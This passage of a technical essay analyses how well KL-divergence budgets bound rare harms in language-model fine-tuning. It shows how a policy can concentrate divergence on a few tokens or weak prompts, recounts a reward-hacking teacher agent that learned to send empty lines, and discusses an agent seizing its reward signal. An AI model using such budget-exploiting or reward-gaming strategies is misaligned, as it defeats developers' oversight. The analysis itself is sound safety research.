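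### What it excludes when harm is rare

Setting q = 1 in the event form gives p ≥ ½ e^(−B), so no selection within the budget can make a harm certain if its base rate is below ½ e^(−B). This result is correct but somewhat weak, because the true threshold is e^(−B). For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, the event form rules out certainty for budgets up to 13.1 nats, the improved constant extends this to 13.4, and the exact limit is 13.8.

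Showing that harm is not certain is a very modest guarantee. For the same harm and a budget of 10 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality implies that at least one output in about 46,000 is harmless, while the exact bound implies that at least almost one in four is harmless.

The inequality is this weak because it has to cover every base rate. At 10 nats, selection can make an event with a base rate of one in 22,000 certain, so the limit on q − p must allow for that event. A one-in-a-million harm is about 45 times rarer, but the formula just adds its base rate to the same limit, as Pinsker's inequality does. A better constant would not help, because even the best possible limit on q − p for all base rates would allow the one-in-a-million harm to reach a probability of 99.996 per cent.

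The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is no more useful for small budgets. To keep the probability of a harm below 1 per cent when its baseline probability is one in a million, a developer relying on this inequality would need a budget of 0.0001 nats, half the budget that would suffice under Pinsker's inequality.

### Giving the base rate more weight

One way to use the base rate is to bound q − γp instead of q − p, where γ is a number greater than 1. A large γ hardly matters for a rare harm, because γp is still small, but it excludes the common events that make the ordinary bound so loose. *On f-Divergences* extends Bretagnolle–Huber in this way:

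q − γp ≤ ½ [ 1 − γ + √( (γ − 1)² + 4γ(1 − e^(−B)) ) ].

Setting γ = 1 gives the original inequality. For a one-in-a-million harm and 2 nats, the best γ is about 340, which lowers the limit on q from 93.0 to 86.5 per cent. The limit cannot go lower, because the right-hand side is above 1 − e^(−B) for every γ.

*On f-Divergences* compares this with a linear bound that Sason and Verdú had proved, which extends Pinsker's inequality to γ above 1:

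q − γp ≤ B / log t, where t is the solution above 1 of t = 1 + γ log t.

With γ = 10,000, log t is 11.67. The limit for the one-in-a-million harm at 2 nats is then 0.01 + 2/11.67, or 18.1 per cent, very close to the exact value of 17.9 per cent. The linear bound is this close because its slope, 1/log t, falls as γ rises, and γ can be larger when the harm is rarer. The bound therefore depends on the logarithm of the base rate, which does not appear in Bretagnolle–Huber, even in its extended form.

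The extended Bretagnolle–Huber bound is still the tighter of the two when the budget is large relative to γ. It becomes tighter above 0.86 nats for γ = 2 and above 2.10 nats for γ = 4. For a γ in the thousands, which suits a rare harm, it becomes tighter only when both bounds allow the harmful event a probability close to 1.

### The three bounds side by side

The table compares the exact bound with Pinsker's inequality and the square-root form of Bretagnolle–Huber. The rows for 1.594 nats mark the budget at which the last two bounds cross.

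| Base harm rate p | Budget B | Exact | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 31.8% |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 35.7% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| 10⁻² | 1.594 (crossing) | 49.6% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 10⁻² | 2 | 58.1% | vacuous | 94.0% |
| 10⁻² | 10 | 100% | vacuous | vacuous |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.2% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 9.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.594 (crossing) | 14.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
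| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 17.9% | vacuous | 93.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 76.3% | vacuous | 99.998% |

Making the harm ten thousand times rarer lowers the exact bound by a factor of three to seven for budgets up to 2 nats. It lowers the other two bounds by one percentage point, which is the change in p.

A developer who knows the base rate p should therefore use the exact bound at every budget. An upper limit on p is enough, because the bound increases with p. If the developer needs an explicit formula and the harm is rare, (B + log 2)/log(1/p) is usually the better substitute.

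Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber are for when the base rate is unknown or the claim must cover all events at once. Pinsker's inequality is tighter below 1.59 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above. The improved Bretagnolle–Huber constant from Gerchinovitz and colleagues lowers this threshold to about 1.34 nats. At budgets well above that, neither inequality gives a reassuring bound to a developer who knows nothing about the base rate. No better inequality could, because a budget of B nats is enough to make an event with a base rate of e^(−B) certain.

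## How a budget adds up over tokens, prompts and repeated use

The bounds so far treat an output as a single draw from P or Q. A language model writes its output one token at a time, answers many prompts and runs many times a day, so a budget in nats means little until the developer says what it covers. A limit of 0.01 nats is much stricter if it applies to a whole conversation than if it applies to each token.

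### The chain rule

Because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its likelihood ratio is a product of token ratios, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum:

log( Q(y)/P(y) ) = Σ log( Q(y_t | y_<t) / P(y_t | y_<t) ).

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. Now average both sides over outputs drawn from Q. The left-hand side becomes D(Q‖P). For each term on the right, first hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one, which gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the earlier tokens. The result is the chain rule:

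D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ Σ D( Q(· | y_<t) ‖ P(· | y_<t) ) ].

The divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over text sampled from Q.

Small divergences per token can add up to a large divergence over a whole response. Suppose a harm has a base rate of one in a million per response, regardless of length, and the divergence is 0.01 nats per token. A response of 100 tokens then has a divergence of 1 nat, which allows a harm probability of up to 9.5 per cent. At 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats and the limit is 76 per cent. From 1,382 tokens on, the bound allows any probability up to 100 per cent.

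*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a budget that grows with output length, allowing mδ nats for an output of m + 1 tokens, with δ fixed. This is convenient for studying very long outputs, but for a harm with a fixed base rate, the bound becomes vacuous once the output is long enough.

A common training penalty has a similar weakness. Many recent training methods start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group's average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a version whose penalty averages the token divergences over the length of the response. A 100-token answer with a total divergence of 1 nat therefore incurs the same penalty as a 10,000-token answer with a total of 100 nats.

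The chain rule also explains an error in how developers enforce the penalty. An early token can lead into text where the two models differ a lot, and the full divergence includes those later differences. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out that the usual token-by-token loss omits them. That loss treats the earlier tokens as fixed and reduces only the divergence at the current token, so training follows at best part of the gradient of the full divergence.

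### How a few tokens can use the whole budget

By the chain rule, a KL budget limits the sum of the per-token divergences, but not how a policy divides that sum among tokens. Suppose one opening token always leads to a harmful response, no other opening does, and the base model picks that token once in a million times. A policy that raises its probability to 76 per cent and otherwise copies the base model has a divergence of 10 nats at the first token and zero at the other 999, for an average of 0.01 nats per token. A developer who tracks only the average cannot distinguish this policy from one that changes every token slightly.

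Slight changes to the probabilities of every token can also be harmful, if the harm depends on many tokens together. The probability of at least 575 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.2 in a million. If each toss instead lands heads 57.5 per cent of the time, that probability rises to about one half, and the KL divergence is 0.0113 nats per toss, or 11.3 nats in total. A text that misleads through hundreds of small word choices would work the same way. A limit of 0.012 nats on every token would rule out the policy with the harmful opening but allow one that spreads slight changes across the text.

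In practice, reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions mainly at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model at every token of the trained versions' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for the other. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed it.

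Other measurements also show that the change is concentrated in a small share of tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovers the trained model's accuracy by replacing a few tokens. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the KL divergence is largest at the opening of a response and falls sharply afterwards. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 5 per cent of the tokens account for half the total change in log-probability, and 10 per cent account for 70 per cent. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and it may not apply to long tasks with tools.

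The Qwen team found that training mostly moves probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This is reassuring, but their measure is not very sensitive to changes in rare tokens. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed log 2, and usually left out the least likely tokens. If training raises a token's probability to one half, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.20 when the token started at one in 200 and 0.22 when it started at one in a million. The KL divergence is 2.0 nats in the first case and 6.2 in the second.

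### Averages over prompts

The chain rule also covers prompts if we treat the prompt as the first part of the output. Users write the prompt, so it has the same distribution under P and Q and adds nothing to the divergence. The total is then the average divergence over prompts. A budget on this average therefore limits the average probability of harm, by the same exact bound as before.

Suppose the base harm rate is one in a million on every prompt and the mean divergence is 0.1 nats. The average harm rate is then at most 1.2 per cent, which a policy reaches by raising the rate to 1.2 per cent on every prompt. A policy can instead diverge by 13.8 nats on about 0.7 per cent of prompts, making harm certain on those, and not at all on the rest.

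If base rates differ, the worst policy uses more of the KL budget on prompts where the base model is already more prone to harm. To make a safety-trained model withstand any later fine-tuning, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, look for the policy with the lowest reward within an average KL budget. This policy is an exponential tilt that, for a yes/no harm, adds the same amount to the log-odds of harm on every prompt.

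Suppose one prompt in a hundred is weak, with a base harm rate of 1 per cent, while the base rate on the others is one in a million, and the KL budget averages 0.1 nats per prompt. The worst policy within this budget raises the harm rate to 98.6 per cent on the weak prompts and 0.7 per cent on the others, using almost half the budget on the weak prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose an average limit because useful fine-tuning has to change the model a lot on the prompts it is meant for.

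The average divergence also depends on who sends the prompts. If a user sends no kind of prompt more than k times as often as users in general do, that user's average divergence is at most k times the budget. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, the bound on a one-in-a-million harm allows a probability of 1 once k reaches 138. Someone searching for a weakness can easily exceed that k by sending the same prompt every time. If that prompt normally makes up a millionth of the traffic, the average budget would have to be below 0.000014 nats to rule out a probability of 1 for that prompt.

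The developer therefore needs to limit the divergence on every prompt. If it is at most 0.1 nats on each one, the probability of harm is at most 1.2 per cent whichever prompt the user picks, provided the base rate on that prompt is one in a million. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, might raise the base rate to 1 per cent. The probability of harm could then be as high as 8.1 per cent.

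No developer can measure the divergence on every possible prompt, but some methods guarantee a limit by design. The bound for best-of-n sampling holds on each prompt separately, and the architecture that Cohen and colleagues built enforces its budget in every conversation.

### Repeated use

A rare harm becomes likely if a system runs often enough. With a limit of 0.01 nats on each output and a base rate of one in a million, each output can be harmful with probability 0.157 per cent. Over 1,000 independent outputs, the probability of at least one harm is then up to

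1 − (1 − 0.00157)^1000 ≈ 79 per cent.

For the base model, it is 0.1 per cent. Under the worst policy, harm becomes more likely than not after 441 outputs.

The outputs don't have to be independent for this calculation to work. They could be steps in one long task, each depending on the steps before it. If the limit of 0.01 nats and the base rate hold at every step, whatever has happened so far, each step is still harmless with probability at least 99.843 per cent. Multiplying over the steps gives the same 79 per cent.

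The thousand limits add up to 10 nats, but a single limit of 10 nats on the total is weaker and doesn't rule out any probability of harm. The base model has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful output in a thousand, so 6.9 nats are enough to make a harmful output certain. A policy can do this by choosing one of the 1,000 outputs at random and making it harmful. Fixing the position in advance would take 13.8 nats, and choosing it at random reduces that by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The random choice requires coordination between outputs, which is possible for an agent taking 1,000 steps in one task but not for a model answering separate users with no shared memory.

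To keep the probability of any harm in 1,000 outputs to 1 per cent, the developer would have to limit the total KL divergence to 0.014 nats, or 0.000014 nats per output.

Training also repeats small steps, and limits on those steps don't simply add up to a limit on the total change. *LoGRA* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for language models, sets a KL budget for each update, starting at 0.0002 nats and falling to 0.00002 over 300 updates. These budgets sum to 0.033 nats, but the final model can be much further than that from the first one. If each update shifted a bell curve of fixed width slightly in the same direction, the divergence from the starting point would grow with the square of the total shift, and 300 updates at these limits would end 8.9 nats away. Real updates partly cancel out, but limiting each update still doesn't set a budget for D(Q‖P).

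### Divergences measured in recent training

Published measurements can be roughly compared with log(1/p), the divergence at which harm can become certain. This divergence is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million harm and 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers) as ways to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The measurements cover mathematics problems (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval). Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned several safety-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most of their runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model. The last column of the table divides 13.8 by the measured average.

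| Training | Measured on | Nats per token | Tokens needed to reach 13.8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning | IFEval | 0.019 | 727 |
| Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 0.084 | 164 |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 0.283 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised fine-tuning | MATH-500 | 0.372 | 37 |
| Several models, fine-tuning on GSM8K | Upper end of most runs | 0.3 | 46 |

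The conversion is crude because it assumes that the average holds over the whole response and that the figures estimate D(Q‖P) accurately. Even so, a worked solution to a competition problem usually runs to hundreds of tokens, so all the mathematics figures put the total near or above 13.8 nats. Divergence that large can't rule out that the models became harmful, but it doesn't show that they did. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety scores fell as the divergence grew, and that helpfulness scores nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token.

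A single token can account for much of the total divergence. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured the divergence at the first generated token on ordinary chat prompts. It averaged 1.35 nats for models trained to make their failures easier to forecast and 2.44 nats for models given supervised fine-tuning. Later tokens can only add to the total. If these figures are for D(Q‖P), the first token alone allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to an average of 12.5 per cent in the first group and 21 per cent in the second. The first group still answered normally about as often as the base model did, while most of the second group's answers broke off after the reasoning or failed in some other way.

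*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports KL divergences so large that they are almost certainly totals for whole responses. For two small models, training with GRPO and a KL penalty gave between 0.4 and 4.1 nats on instruction-following and general-knowledge questions. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it gave 35 and 71 nats. Supervised fine-tuning gave between 9 and 61 nats on the first two tasks and between 847 and 1,255 on the puzzle. These are estimates of D(P‖Q), the reverse of the divergence in the bound, from only 100 examples each, so they indicate only the rough scale. The model with a divergence of 71 nats did slightly better on unrelated tasks than it had before training, so a large divergence does not necessarily do damage.

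A model trained with reinforcement learning can stay relatively close to the base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a reward for success and no KL term. At the same accuracy, these models had moved less from the base model than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. This seems to be because reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere.

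Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, training with a yes/no reward leads to the always-successful policy closest to the starting model P. If the model can represent P conditioned on success, that is the closest such policy. Training a model that starts out succeeding 30 per cent of the time would then move it only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. But the experiments measured the KL divergence only on prompts from the new task, so the measurements give no bound for the prompts where a harm might occur.

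In practice, training can move a model further from the original than its improvement requires. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, shows the divergence growing gradually throughout reinforcement learning. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained a model for many steps on one fixed batch of its own answers, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, limiting how far the copy could move. The copy did as well as the teacher or better with a much smaller divergence, which means that much of the teacher's divergence had produced no improvement. A developer still has to include that divergence when bounding the probability of harm.

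### Training without a KL term

Many current recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, leaves it out of the objective. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists five more that do the same: Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the term and also reported large gains.

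Developers give several reasons for dropping the KL penalty. When the Skywork team tried it, it held the model so close to the reference that scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero because its model must learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the base model rarely does. The *GLM-5* (2026) report removes the penalty to speed up improvement. The penalty also requires a second copy of the model, which wouldn't fit in memory on the two GPUs available for *Aryabhata 2* (2026). Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) report says the resources needed for that copy aren't justified, since under GRPO the model "diverges substantially regardless".

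The argument that a KL penalty restricts exploration follows from the exact bound, which limits rare successes as tightly as equally rare harms. DeepSeek's developers varied the strength of the penalty by subject for V3.2 and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

Without a KL term, most of these recipes still limit each update through clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio outside a narrow range. The ratio compares the new model with the recent version that generated the data, so clipping does not limit the distance from the original base model.

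A KL term may also measure divergence from something other than a safe base. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's KL penalty measured divergence from a recent version of the model. GRPO collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards without this penalty, which seems to be a strong argument for keeping one, even though it doesn't measure divergence from a safe base. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final stage that trains one model to minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten specialist teachers, which reinforcement learning had already changed. The final model can match these teachers closely and still be far from any model with a measured harm rate.

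## Reversed divergence and an imperfect base model

The bounds so far assume a limit on D(Q‖P) and a base distribution P that is itself the trusted behaviour. But some training methods limit D(P‖Q) instead, and a base language model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Either difference can let a harm become common even if the trusted behaviour never includes it.

### Limiting D(P‖Q) instead

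Suppose the base never does harm, and take the mixture

Q = e^(−B) P + (1 − e^(−B)) R,

where R is any distribution over harmful outputs. This system behaves like the base with probability e^(−B) and otherwise does harm. Every output that P can produce is e^B times likelier under P than under Q, so the log ratio is B for all of them and D(P‖Q) is exactly B. The probability of harm has gone from zero to 1 − e^(−B), which is 63 per cent at 1 nat. The usual divergence, D(Q‖P), is infinite for this mixture.

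No other Q within the budget gives the harmful event a higher probability. The data-processing inequality gives d(p‖q) ≤ D(P‖Q), and when p is zero the left-hand side is log(1/(1 − q)). The budget limits this to at most B, so q is at most 1 − e^(−B).

The reversed divergence is so permissive because it averages over outputs drawn from P. It measures how much rarer the base's outputs have become and ignores outputs that the base never produces. R can therefore consist of arbitrarily harmful outputs without changing the divergence.

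For rare harms, the base rate p makes almost no difference either. The same mixture works for any p, and it stays within the budget because Q is at least e^(−B) times P everywhere.

| Budget | Limit on D(Q‖P), p = 0 | Limit on D(Q‖P), p = 10⁻⁶ | Limit on D(P‖Q), p = 0 or 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 17.9% | 86.5% |
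| 10 | 0% | 76% | 99.995% |

A small advantage of the reversed limit is that harm can never become certain, because Q must still produce everything P produces. At 20 nats, this means at least one output in 485 million is harmless.

Issa and colleagues give a closed formula for any base rate. If q is at most one half, then

q ≤ 1 − e^(−B − h(p)),

where h is the binary entropy. To prove it, write d(p‖q) as p log((1 − q)/q) − log(1 − q) − h(p). The first term is not negative when q is at most one half, so dropping it leaves −log(1 − q) ≤ B + h(p).

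The condition is awkward because it restricts the same probability that the formula bounds. For a rare harm it holds automatically at budgets below about 0.69 nats, since raising q to one half takes log 2 − h(p) nats. At larger budgets the formula can fail. With a base rate of 1 per cent and 1 nat it gives 65.2 per cent, and the true maximum is 65.4. A second bound, which Issa and colleagues derive from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, needs no such condition. For every positive t,

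q ≤ (1 − e^(−B − tp)) / (1 − e^(−t)).

For a base rate of one in a million and a KL budget of 1 nat, t = 10 gives 63.2 per cent, which agrees with the exact value to three significant figures.

### Which direction training limits

Most KL penalties in language-model training apply to D(Q‖P), the direction the earlier bounds need. Machine-learning papers usually call this the "reverse" KL and D(P‖Q) the "forward" KL, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives D(Q‖P) as the standard penalty for training on automatically checked answers, although it mostly sets the penalty's coefficient to zero and so limits neither direction.

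The choice of which divergence to penalise often depends on which samples are available. Estimating D(Q‖P) requires outputs from the model in training, which online reinforcement learning generates anyway, while estimating D(P‖Q) requires outputs from the base model. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains on a fixed set of answers that the reference model generated in advance, so it penalises D(P‖Q).

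Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses the reversed direction, but applies it between each policy and the next rather than between the base and the final model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared the two directions for this kind of step limit and found that TRPO's gave steadier training but lower final performance, apparently because the policy became too conservative. A limit on D(P‖Q) slows ordinary learning yet allows a lot of harm, because it requires the new policy to keep doing everything the old one did but hardly restricts what it may add.

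The direction of the KL penalty can greatly change the optimal policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the training objective for each direction. Suppose the penalty's coefficient is 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a single output that the base never produces and 0 for everything else. With a penalty on D(Q‖P), the optimal policy never produces that output. With a penalty on D(P‖Q), the objective is at best q + 0.1 log(1 − q), where q is the output's new probability, and this is largest at q = 0.9. If the base produced the output once in a million times, the optimal probability would be 2.2 per cent under the usual penalty, D(Q‖P), and still 90 per cent under the reversed one.

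Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, chose the reversed penalty because they wanted a model to find solutions outside the base model's range. They prove that when the objective also rewards randomness, the optimal policy's probability for any output that is impossible under the base model depends only on that output's reward. This helps if the reward reliably checks a mathematical answer, but with a flawed reward it would extend the search to outputs for which the base model provides no evidence of safety.

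The effect is less clear in their experiments. On competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, the standard penalty led to success on 25 per cent of the 2024 problems and 17 per cent of the 2025 ones. Reversing the penalty alone gave 20 and 22 per cent. The full method, which also reweights the reference model according to reward, reached 35 and 48 per cent, so most of the gain came from the combination. The standard penalty could work on these problems because a language model assigns a small probability even to solutions it has never produced.

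### A base that only imitates

Language models are first trained to imitate text from some source T. This training minimises the average log loss of the model P on that text, which amounts to minimising D(T‖P). If T is the behaviour of trusted people, this is a reversed limit, with T as the safe distribution and P as the new one. A small D(T‖P) means that P does most of what these people do, but it is a much weaker limit on what else P might do.

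The developer then limits D(Q‖P) and hopes that Q is close to T. A small D(Q‖P) doesn't guarantee this, even if D(T‖P) is also small, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is at most the length of any detour. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes/no action. The trusted policy T never takes the action, the imitator P takes it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1, and Q is identical to P. Then D(Q‖P) is zero and D(T‖P) is below ε, but D(Q‖T) is infinite because Q sometimes takes the action and T never does.

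The two kinds of slack also compound. Suppose T never does harm and D(T‖P) is only 0.01 nats. By the reversed bound, the imitator P may do harm up to 1.0 per cent of the time. With a budget of 1 nat on D(Q‖P), Q may then do harm up to about 36 per cent of the time. If 0.01 nats is instead the imitation error per token, it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and P itself could do harm nearly always.

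These are worst cases, and an imitator's errors won't necessarily be harmful ones. Cohen and colleagues, however, give a more specific argument that an optimiser will find errors it can use.

### Why a careful imitator leaves an opening

The argument concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator updates the weights after each of the demonstrator's actions and predicts the next action with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

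By the theorem, once a simple event E happens for the first time, some policy with nearly the highest achievable reward is within a fixed number of nats of the imitator for the rest of the agent's life.

Any program that describes the demonstrator can be modified to behave identically until E happens and then pursue the reward. The modified program is longer by Δ bits, which cover a description of the reward function, a description of E, a reward target and a constant amount of code for planning. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E first happens, programs that switch to pursuing the reward therefore hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

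The imitator then gives every future course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at most Δ log 2 everywhere, and so is the divergence, in nats. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, so its bound is about twice as large as necessary.) In effect, the agent conditions the imitator on one of the imitator's own hypotheses, and the divergence has the usual bound, the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's weight.

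This KL divergence depends on neither the length of the agent's life nor the safety of the demonstrator. An agent can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and only then use its budget. More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of step number T is always unprecedented, and there are always large numbers with short descriptions still to come.

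How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem doesn't specify. A Δ of 14 bits is 9.7 nats, and a Δ of 1,000 bits is 693. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, but it has to cover a search procedure and Bayes' rule, and even compact code for those probably takes hundreds of bits. A Δ that large would rule out such a policy for an agent with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, but not for an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token, whose budget reaches 693 nats after 69,300 tokens.

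The theorem also matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, for example if the surest way to a permanently high reward is to seize control of the reward signal and keep people from interfering. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. Such an imitator does not rule out strange behaviour in new situations, and the optimiser exploits this.

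### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model without fine-tuning, and the same model wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

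The agent had a total KL budget for the episode. At each token, a network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use and which tokens to favour. The system then mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's own, using binary search to find the proportion that gave the chosen divergence. After drawing each token, the system subtracted that token's log ratio from the remaining budget. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero over the first half. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though the researchers discarded one of the four because it learned to collect much less reward than the others.

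The agents learned to send empty lines, because an empty line from the teacher tends to draw an empty line from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Empty lines are short, so many of these scores fit into 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or produce empty lines reliably, but it used almost its whole budget to make them more likely and had moderate success.

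Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds very little divergence.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The base model counts as having a budget of zero.

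| Comparison | Larger budget judged better | Larger budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Each increase in the KL budget made the teacher worse and simpler. GPT-3.5-turbo is a crude judge, but the gaps are large, and ignoring the student is plainly bad teaching.

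The researchers also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Despite the lower average, the teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a larger part of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

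They also use the result to argue that the agent is further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an agent within 10 nats of the training data could be silent every time only if the teacher were persistently silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations in the data, which they find implausible. The argument is weaker for an agent that is silent in only some conversations. An agent that fell silent in half of them could be within 10 nats even if the teacher were silent in only about one in two billion conversations in the data.

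The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage is due to Mixtral's errors as an imitator. Even if the base model copied its data perfectly, a budget of ten nats would let an agent make any one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. The experiment also didn't test the theory's link between high reward and simplicity. As Cohen and colleagues say, silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but it isn't simple because it is the best strategy. They did observe an agent that uses some of its KL budget once to push a language model into a simple pattern, which the model then continues almost unaided.

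### Whether unlikely outcomes stay unlikely

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless prefer KL divergence to other limits. They write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a KL limit "ensures they remain very unlikely". The exact bound shows that this holds only if the budget is far below log(1/p).

For a harm with a base rate p of one in a million, a budget of 0.1 nats keeps the harm's probability at or below 1.2 per cent, which many people would still not call very unlikely. The experiment's smaller budget, 10 nats, lets the probability reach 76 per cent. The larger one doesn't limit it at all, because log(1/p) is only 13.8 nats. Keeping the probability to 1 per cent with a budget of 10 nats would take a base rate of about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

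The statement holds for outcomes that have zero probability under the base model. But as the paper's own theorem shows, its weakness is that standard language models and open-minded Bayesian imitators give every behaviour a nonzero probability.

Their case against a total variation limit is stronger. It rests on the theorem, mentioned earlier, that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a limit, even if the base is perfectly trustworthy. Suppose the agent instead raised the probability of some inferior action. It could then move a small part of that increase to the best action. Taking this probability from the inferior action would reduce the distance from the base by the amount moved, and adding it to the best action would increase the distance by at most the same amount. The agent would stay within the limit and earn more reward, so its original policy can't have been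 optimal.

An agent with a total variation limit of 0.1 can therefore move 10 per cent of its probability to the reward-maximising course of action, however unlikely the base model is to take it. If that course is a catastrophe that the trusted people would never cause, its probability rises from zero to 10 per cent.

A sufficiently small total variation limit caps harm, since no probability can rise by more than the limit, but it also prevents nearly all useful change. To keep the probability of a harm from rising from one in a million to more than 1 per cent, the limit has to be just under 0.01, so no behaviour's probability can change by more than one percentage point. A KL budget of 0.082 nats gives the same protection against that harm and lets the probabilities of common behaviours shift by up to about 20 percentage points.

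### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues keep KL divergence but propose a different base model, an imitator designed to underestimate how likely each action is. The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns it. If the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do with probability equal to the shortfall.

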